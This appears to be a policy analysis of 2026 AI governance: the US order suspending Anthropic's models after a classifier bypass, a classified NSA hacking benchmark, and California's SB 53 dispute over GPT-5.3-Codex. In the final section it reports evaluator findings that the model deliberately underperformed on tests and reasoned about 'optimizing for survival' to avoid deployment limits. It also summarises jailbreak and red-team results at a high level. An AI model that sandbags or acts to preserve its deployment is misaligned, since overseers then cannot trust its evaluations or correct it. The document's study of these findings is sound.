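Anthropic's explanation depends on how it sets its classifiers. They block clearly harmful requests, such as to build a chain of attacks, and requests that could serve either attack or defence. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A bypass that unblocks only requests in this margin is a failure of the safeguards but gives an attacker almost nothing. A "universal" jailbreak, which unblocks a range of harmful tasks, would be far more serious.

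Anthropic gave the same work to other models to show that Amazon's bypass was minor. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of anything Amazon had found.

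This is good evidence about the results in Amazon's report, but Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its account omits the prompts and the number of attempts, which can change a result considerably. Other models matched Fable 5 on a few easy tasks, but this does not show that the same method would have failed to unlock harder ones. Anthropic said the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but that claim covers only what testers had seen so far.

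The UK AISI had separately found a more worrying weakness. Xander Davies, who leads its red team (a group that tests systems by attacking them), reported on 9 June that his colleagues had taken a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, their method sometimes worked for several steps of a simulated attack with software tools. Some early coverage linked the order to this finding, but Anthropic later confirmed that the Amazon report came before the government's decision.

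### Whether the order classified capability or safeguards

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that the models would be diverted to a hostile country's military intelligence. That risk is serious only if the models can do something such a user wants and the user can get access to them. Lutnick therefore had to assume a high level of hacking ability, but he did not define that level or give a score or test that another developer could apply to its own model. Anthropic's CB-2 finding on chemical and biological weapons played no reported part in the decision.

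The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the hacking safeguards lifted, so Amazon's bypass cannot explain the whole order. For Mythos 5, who had access was more relevant. Semafor reported that American officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

The way Lutnick lifted the controls supports the reading that the order was a judgement about access and safeguards, based on an assumption about capability that nobody disputed. On 26 June he released the less protected model to a list of approved institutions, while the more protected one remained unavailable to everyone. A government concerned only with what each version could do would have released the more protected one first. By 30 June he had lifted the controls on both, although Anthropic had described no change to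 the underlying model.

### Anthropic's objections and the government's reasons

Anthropic complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic argued that because every developer's safeguards have some weaknesses, applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

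Lutnick's letter named the type of risk that the law requires but did not say what the models had done to create it. Two news reports that seem to conflict can therefore both be right. Reuters reported that the letter cited a fear of foreign military intelligence, while Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The two sides also differ over how much warning Anthropic had. Sacks says the administration first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that chief executive Dario Amodei refused. Anthropic's published accounts do not mention this request. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration had contacted Anthropic that Friday, so the request, the refusal and the order may all have come on the same day. The same person said the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. If so, officials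 changed their minds within three days, though Amazon's report would have given them new evidence.

Officials could reasonably argue that they had to act before they knew everything, since a successful attack does lasting damage and a company can restore access within hours. That would justify a pause of a few days while testers checked the report, but it is a weaker reason for keeping Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. The shutdown also took the model away from people who used it for defence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

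Some also suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. In mid-June, Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. But on 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were not worried only about Anthropic.

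In a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, what would lead the department to lift the order, and whether officials had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the law on emerging technology. Kessler told the July hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

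### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic's public claims matched the government's assumption. In its launch post, Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". It also warned that, without safeguards, people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage. These claims made a small failure look more alarming, because a gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is better at hacking.

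The dispute was about the safeguards. Anthropic had introduced Fable 5 as a model "we've made safe for general use". It reported that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tests, but noted that nobody had tried to evade the classifiers in those tests. Outside bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of work. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK AISI had made progress towards one and that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. In the system card, Anthropic described breaking the safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

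Amazon's finding is consistent with the more careful of these claims, because the bypass it found was narrow, not universal. "Safe for general use" is vaguer, and whether it is true depends on whether Anthropic is right that the bypass gave access only to harmless work or Sacks is right about a cyber weapon.

Anthropic was less forthcoming in its statement of 12 June, the day of the order. It repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak but left out the UK AISI's progress. It also said it had received no report of a concerning narrow jailbreak that led to a "harmful result". That is hard to reconcile with the malicious answers Davies had described three days earlier, unless "harmful result" means damage in the real world.

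The statement also described the evidence as a few minor vulnerabilities and did not mention the code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic disclosed the code on 30 June, along with its finding that weaker models could write it. The company may not have had the full details on 12 June, although it said then that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order.

### What ended the order

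During the talks, officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg in a report carried by Fortune (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It says the classifier stops that method in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

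Both statements are Anthropic's own, and the percentage applies only to the method that Amazon reported. If 99% of attempts were blocked and each attempt was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Repeated attempts would also give Anthropic more chances to detect the user through monitoring.

The new classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic was more permissive with Opus 5, which it released in July. The company says Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5 except that it allows work on vulnerabilities in source code, which fits its view that such work is often harmless. But Anthropic judged Opus 5 substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it finds, so the same permission might be riskier in Fable 5.

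Anthropic reported in a post that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be the most useful evidence in the case, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, but it is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, weak safeguards probably don't explain the order. Officials may have thought even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

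The government's letters support the general conclusion but contain no test results. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that BIS had evaluated the diversion risks and that appropriate safeguards were in place for trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the controls after an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by both models (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

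Both parties confirm that Anthropic also made commitments. It promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It also offered computing power for joint research. Anthropic described these measures as an expansion of nearly two years of cooperation.

Lutnick's letter made Anthropic's commitments look more like conditions. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter cited the company's commitments to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on releases of current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. Because the new classifier and the commitments were introduced together,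 outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier alone would have been enough to get the controls lifted.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two. A company with a commercial interest in low scores should not set the scale alone, but an agreed version would have helped both sides argue more precisely in June.

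The order may also influence other developers. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the July hearing that companies now know BIS can restrict the spread of their models if they stay outside the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. President Trump had signed that executive order ten days before Lutnick's first letter.

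## The classified United States test for covered frontier models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a class of AI models called "covered frontier models". A model qualifies if it is good enough at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold. The tests are classified, and neither the threshold nor a list of the models in the class is public.

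### A class defined by hacking ability

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The group, led by the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult other officials, including the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement.

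Read strictly, the order has the director set the threshold but does not say who applies it to each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes the director does both, and objects that no outsider could then catch a mistake. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

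A poor harness can hide much of what a model can do, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, so testers who used one could mistakenly leave a dangerous model out of the class. Because the test is classified, outside experts could not find such a fault.

The order uses a capability test instead of the compute thresholds in EU and Californian law. This avoids the main weakness of those thresholds, since the test can cover a small, efficient model that hacks well and exclude a huge one that hacks badly. But developers cannot predict how their models will score on a test they have never seen. The agencies must also "maintain" the benchmark, so a developer whose last model fell outside the class cannot be sure that the same standard will apply to the next one.

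The class is narrower than those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks because it covers only hacking. A model that could help experts design a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

### The 30-day review

A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get early access so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

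The order places the 30 days before a model's release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a window before public release. A developer that planned to give its partners a model on 31 October would give the government access from 1 October. The public might not get the model until December, because the order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

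The order also does not specify what happens if the government has not finished its review after 30 days. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes that the developer should then be free to release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. She cites the two-week limited release of GPT-5.6, which left it unclear when the review period begins and what justifies extending it.

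Being a trusted partner is valuable. If two hospital groups use the same records software and only one is a partner, the partner could use the new model to find and fix weaknesses in its systems weeks before the other group had access. The order has no criteria for choosing between them. De Mooy calls this industrial policy without accountability, and the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

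In return for access, the order promises developers "appropriate" protection for their confidential information and intellectual property, and measures against hacking and disloyal insiders. It does not say whether "access" means using the running model or receiving a copy of its weights, which would be far more damaging to lose. Mondaq (2026) notes that the order left the details to the agencies. A closing clause says the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need a separate contract or another law to rely on. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could also attract attackers.

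### What is known about the August framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House then decided not to publish it. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that officials previewed it for selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

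Press reports give a rough idea of the test's scope. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as measuring whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. People familiar with the plans told Politico that the vetting would cover only the top American models and exempt cheaper ones. If so, a cheap model with strong hacking skills might escape review, and one of the main advantages of a capability test would be lost.

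Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also asked for records identifying the trusted partners and the legal authority for the framework. Its *Complaint* (2026) accuses the government of "deciding which models may be released, when, and to whom" almost entirely in secret.

On 30 October, the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog's account of the government's index, one is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government said it was withholding this document because it contains classified information, is protected by another statute, and is a privileged internal document.

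The claim of privilege looks weakest, because courts generally do not let agencies use it to hide rules they actually apply, and officials had already shown companies the framework. But the government needs only one valid reason to withhold a passage. Its position that it cannot release a single sentence of the 60 pages is harder to believe. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reported that a White House spokesperson had earlier defended the secrecy by saying the government would not "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified. That suggests at least some of the material was unclassified.

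No public list shows which models have been assessed under the framework. GPT-5.6 had its limited release before the framework existed. Astra is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI released it a month after the framework was finished and rated it Critical for hacking, but the government has not published a designation. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models covered among the things unknown to outsiders.

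Later federal announcements did not fill the gap. Trump and six technology companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls and auditors in September, and a meeting on 3 December set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### CAISI's testing agreements

The government was testing unreleased models before the order. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had signed similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

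The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments.

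CAISI's tests are broader than the NSA's benchmark because they cover capabilities relevant to national security in general, not only hacking. They also have no fixed legal consequence. A bad result may lead the developer to fix a weakness, but it does not put the model in a class.

The order does not mention CAISI or say whether CAISI's tests count towards a designation, but it gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through the director of NIST. The two processes could easily be combined if CAISI tested a model under its existing agreement and passed the results to the NSA, which would save the developer from preparing two sets of tests. The order also does not say whether the government should get a version of the model without safeguards. Testing only the public version could miss the ability the class is meant to capture.

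The two bodies have since worked together on voluntary guidance for handling incidents during AI training and testing, which they issued with CISA in October. CAISI had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported.

CAISI's testing offers some evidence that review before release is useful. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that CAISI says its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI found vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. But outsiders may now learn less about CAISI's work. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

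### The argument over secrecy

Defenders of secrecy have good reasons to hide the test tasks. A realistic hacking benchmark might contain flaws in equipment that hospitals and power companies still use, and publishing it would give attackers a list of targets. Developers who knew the tasks could also train a model to solve them or to fail them. Detailed scores could help a rival intelligence service identify which American models are worth stealing.

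A column in Semafor defends the secrecy on different grounds. It argues that the science of AI safety is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, and that private companies know more about it than the government does. On this view, the framework's real purpose is to give officials early knowledge of new hacking abilities, for both attack and defence, which they would naturally keep private. This may well be right, but it undermines any claim that the review protects the public by approving safe models. If the criteria are still immature, outside experts might also help improve them.

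In Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that a rulebook can restrain companies only if people outside them know the rules. In banking, for example, outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. In September his group and more than two dozen others, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. The two sides are therefore closer than the dispute suggests.

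The letter also argues that secrecy favours the largest companies, because a developer that has seen the framework can plan for it. Stan (2026) makes the same point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. If the framework exempts all but the top models, most small developers lose little for now, but they cannot check whether they are exempt. This matters most to a developer that publishes its model's weights, because it cannot recall the weights if officials later decide that the model should have been reviewed first.

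The Federation of American Scientists proposes a way to check the tests without publishing them. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models before government agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would test. They could catch technical errors, but many depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of the developers.

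### Whether the review works as a licence

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, so a developer can skip the review without breaking the order. The NSA can test a public model without asking its developer, but the order does not let it demand an unreleased one. The claim in Breaking Defense (2026) that there is "no opting-out" of the NSA's oversight can therefore only be true of the benchmarking.

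The disclaimer covers only that section of the order. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the export-control powers that Commerce used against Anthropic's two models ten days later. In July, Kessler made the link explicit by warning developers that stay outside the voluntary process. A developer deciding whether to take part has to consider that threat as well as the order's wording.

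Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Mondaq says more cautiously that participation may prove close to mandatory, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. Mondaq's description fits the evidence better, because a licensing system normally makes it illegal to release a model without permission, and no known case shows what happens to a developer that openly refuses review. Anthropic's case doesn't show this, since the government had reportedly helped to test Fable 5 before its release. But a developer under this kind of pressure lacks some of the protections that a licensing system would give it, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal.

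### A public threshold with secret tests

De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold and keeping the tests classified. American export rules have long done something similar with encryption and chips. For example, they have applied to many products that use symmetric encryption with keys longer than 56 bits. In symmetric encryption, the same key locks and unlocks a message. A company could check its product against the rule without knowing how the NSA breaks codes. Rules for computing hardware also use published measures of performance.

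The comparison has a weakness, because any engineer can read a key's length from a product's design, but a threshold such as "can break into well-defended systems without human help" has to be tested, and people can disagree about the result. The word "many" in OpenAI's Critical threshold left this kind of doubt about Astra. If the government published the wording of its threshold, developers would know what worries it, but many would still be unsure whether their model met the threshold.

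De Mooy anticipates part of this problem and suggests a public screen, based on compute or broad capabilities, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Models caught by the screen would then undergo classified tests. She warns against relying on compute alone. The screen might cover, for instance, any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any smaller model that can complete a simulated attack on a company network. The government could publish this rule without revealing a classified test.

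A public threshold would also give developers a reason to test less thoroughly, so that their results stay under it. The government's own tests are the main protection against this, but under a voluntary framework the government can run them before release only if the developer agrees.

### Comparing a secret score with a public claim

Checking a developer's public claim against the government's result requires access to both, and the order gives very few people that access.

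| Record | NSA | Developer | Public and investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's public claims | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's own test results | If the developer shares them | Yes | Only what the developer publishes |
| Government's assessment | Yes | If the government shares it | No |

The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A developer might then learn that the NSA had scored its model far above or below its own estimate, but it could not publish the assessment if it was classified. NSA officials can compare their score with the developer's estimate, but the order does not require them to do so or to correct a misleading advertisement. The order also does not penalize developers for giving reviewers selective information, whereas the AI Act sets fines for incomplete or misleading information. General federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly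 to officials, but this does not cover exaggerated claims to customers.

De Mooy notes that a developer could advertise that its model had successfully completed the 30-day review. Suppose Tamarisk, the fictional company, does so. The NSA may have found the model too weak for the class, it may have found the model highly dangerous and spent the month protecting government networks, or the testers may have run out of time. Tamarisk's statement is true in all three cases, and many customers would take it as an endorsement each time.

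Even if a leak showed that the NSA had not classed Astra as a covered frontier model, OpenAI's Critical rating could still be right, because the NSA might have set a higher threshold or tested an earlier version. Outsiders could not answer any of the five comparison questions about the government's side.

A short unclassified notice would help by stating the model version, the test date, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the model entered the class. That would answer three of the five questions without revealing any test tasks, and a published threshold would give at least a general idea of what qualifies a model for the class. The notice would tell spies which models the NSA considers dangerous, but developers already advertise their models' hacking abilities. De Mooy asks for less specific disclosures, namely yearly statistics on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice whenever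 a review leads to restrictions. She argues that classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

The task and the score would remain secret, so someone with a security clearance would have to make the full comparison for the public. An inspector general or a congressional committee could compare the NSA's assessment with the developer's launch claims and report any serious mismatch without disclosing the tests.

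## California's ban on misleading statements and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Under the federal framework, the government sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and keeps it secret. In California, each large developer writes and publishes its own thresholds, and the state can fine it for not following them. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, set these rules and also forbids developers from misleading people about the most serious risks of their models. Within six weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it.

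### Whose thresholds the law enforces

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. As under the AI Act, the total includes fine-tuning, so a company can fall under the law by further training an existing model that is just below the threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

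These two numbers determine which companies the law covers, but not which models are dangerous. To identify dangerous models, the law relies on a frontier AI framework that each large developer must write, publish and comply with. The framework must address ten topics, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model meets one, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. SB 53 does not prescribe any capability thresholds or controls, and OpenAI's "High" level for hacking matters in California because OpenAI included it in its framework.

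The law does define the harm that frameworks must address. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a criminal carries out by closely directing a model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it causes.

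OpenAI wrote the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework for severe harm, which it defines as harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under California's definition but too small to count as severe under OpenAI's. Whether a framework with that gap satisfies the law is debatable.

A developer can also change its framework without the state's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not specify which version binds the developer in the meantime.

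The state itself has less freedom to adjust the law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general revise the definitions of a frontier model and developer by regulation. Under the final version, the Department of Technology instead recommends changes to the Legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027. If 10^26 FLOP becomes a poor proxy for capability, legislators will have to pass a new law to change the threshold.

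### What a developer may not say

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must be met, so a sincere but careless claim is not exempt.

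The ban covers statements of any kind, including interviews, launch posts and confidential filings. In this respect it is wider than the AI Act's provision on fines, which does not mention public statements, but its subject matter is much narrower. If the fictional company Tamarisk exaggerates its model's programming skills, SB 53 does not apply. A claim that the model finds security holes better than human experts is a borderline case, because it describes an ability without stating the risk. The statement "nobody could use our model to black out a city" is plainly a claim about catastrophic risk.

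A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue per violation, compared with a 3% cap under the AI Act. The law leaves open how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether a company that made the same false claim in ten interviews had committed one violation or ten.

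A large developer faces the same penalty if it fails to publish or submit a required document, report a serious incident, or comply with its own framework. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misread its framework might escape a penalty for saying it had complied but still face one for not complying.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers all frontier developers, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. A start-up with a 10^26 FLOP model and $100 million in revenue could lie about catastrophic risk without facing a penalty under that clause. The attorney general might still use another law, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

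### A published record and a confidential one

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their risks in two places:

| | Transparency report | Summary for the Office of Emergency Services |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A new or substantially modified model that the developer releases | Catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models |
| Timing | Before or at release | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
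| Readers | Anyone | State staff with a specific need to know |

In the transparency report, a large developer summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic information, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A system card can serve as the report. Developers may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

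The internal-use summaries cover the period before a model's release, which the transparency reports miss. Developers often work with a model for weeks or months before releasing it, and they may never release it. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests because they could help an attacker. In early 2026 the Office of Emergency Services had not yet launched its official reporting system and gave developers only contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

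Suppose Tamarisk writes in its transparency report that its model cannot carry out a long attack unaided, but tells the Office of Emergency Services that a model it uses internally can. The ban covers both statements, and one of them is false unless they concern different versions or test conditions.

The attorney general could have trouble discovering the contradiction. SB 53 expressly allows the Office of Emergency Services to share incident reports with other state agencies, but the provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. He could demand Tamarisk's summaries, but he would need some reason to suspect a problem. Both records are only summaries, so he would probably also need the underlying test results.

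### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that can carry out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI rated it High for hacking as a precaution, writing in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. The system card could also serve as the transparency report.

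OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced ways to exploit software, automating a whole attack, and working consistently. It used one test for each skill. A model had to pass all three tests to count as High, but passing them did not prove that the model was High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

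The clearest improvement was on a set of 15 simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex broke through 12 of them, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI counted a network as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so even a model that usually fails could pass. OpenAI acknowledged that real networks would have stronger defences and more distractions. In a separate test by Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex failed every multi-stage attack scenario.

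On this evidence, "cannot rule out" was an accurate description. Chief executive Sam Altman was less careful. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that he called the model the first to hit the High category, which sounds as if OpenAI had found that it had the ability.

### Two readings of OpenAI's framework

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating for hacking meant OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, such as deceiving the developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding the model's true abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before deployment, and so had broken a commitment that SB 53 made binding.

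OpenAI had anticipated the argument in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal deployment of a model rated High for hacking required safeguards, regardless of the model's long-range autonomy (its ability to work independently for long periods). OpenAI said it had meant to require safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, so on its reading the requirement did not apply.

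The two readings give different results unless the model is clearly autonomous:

| When safeguards are required | No long-range autonomy | Autonomy uncertain | Long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project: High hacking ability is enough | Required | Required | Required |
| OpenAI: both abilities are needed | Not required | Depends on who has to prove what | Required |

OpenAI conceded that the wording could be read the way the Midas Project reads it, which helps the group's case. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, went further, saying that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The timing also weakens OpenAI's position. If OpenAI noticed the problem before the launch, it could have revised the framework and published its reasons, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it explained its intention in the system card and promised to make the point more explicit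 in future versions.

OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose better. To escape from a company's computers or sabotage its research, a model would have to pursue a plan over a long period without being stopped. Hacking skill would help, but a model that loses track of its aims after an hour would still be unlikely to succeed. A company could sensibly reserve its most expensive internal controls for models that can both hack and carry out long plans.

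Even on that reading, OpenAI needed a good reason to believe that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted in the card that it had no robust tests for this ability and no settled threshold. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and on the judgement of its own experts.

The card's other results are mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. However, Irregular often had to restart GPT-5.3-Codex because it asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions. GPT-5.3-Codex also did slightly worse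 than its predecessor at diagnosing problems from OpenAI's research.

This evidence neither shows that the model had long-range autonomy nor rules it out. OpenAI assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not exclude it, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had not seen enough evidence of it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have applied the safeguards even on its own reading.

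For five months, OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of Codex models, but it reviewed the activity afterwards and could not stop harm as it happened. The company wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. That admission would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it had met the requirement anyway.

It also wrote that it had no evidence yet that the model was inclined to escape or sabotage research. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low overall rates of deception. But the model sometimes did badly on purpose in biology or chemistry tests, and in some cases its reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. Apollo also found that the model was better than earlier models at sabotage when told to attempt it. These short tests in a simple simulated setting are weak evidence of what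 the model would do inside a company, but they are still a reason to want the safeguards.

### Whether OpenAI misled anyone

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The ban applies because this is a statement about compliance. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, the statement was probably false, and OpenAI would have to rely on the good-faith exception.

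The system card is OpenAI's best evidence of good faith. A company trying to hide the issue would hardly have disclosed the ambiguity, the missing tests and the limits of its monitoring on launch day. It is harder to say whether OpenAI's confidence was reasonable, since it had no direct test of the ability its argument depended on.

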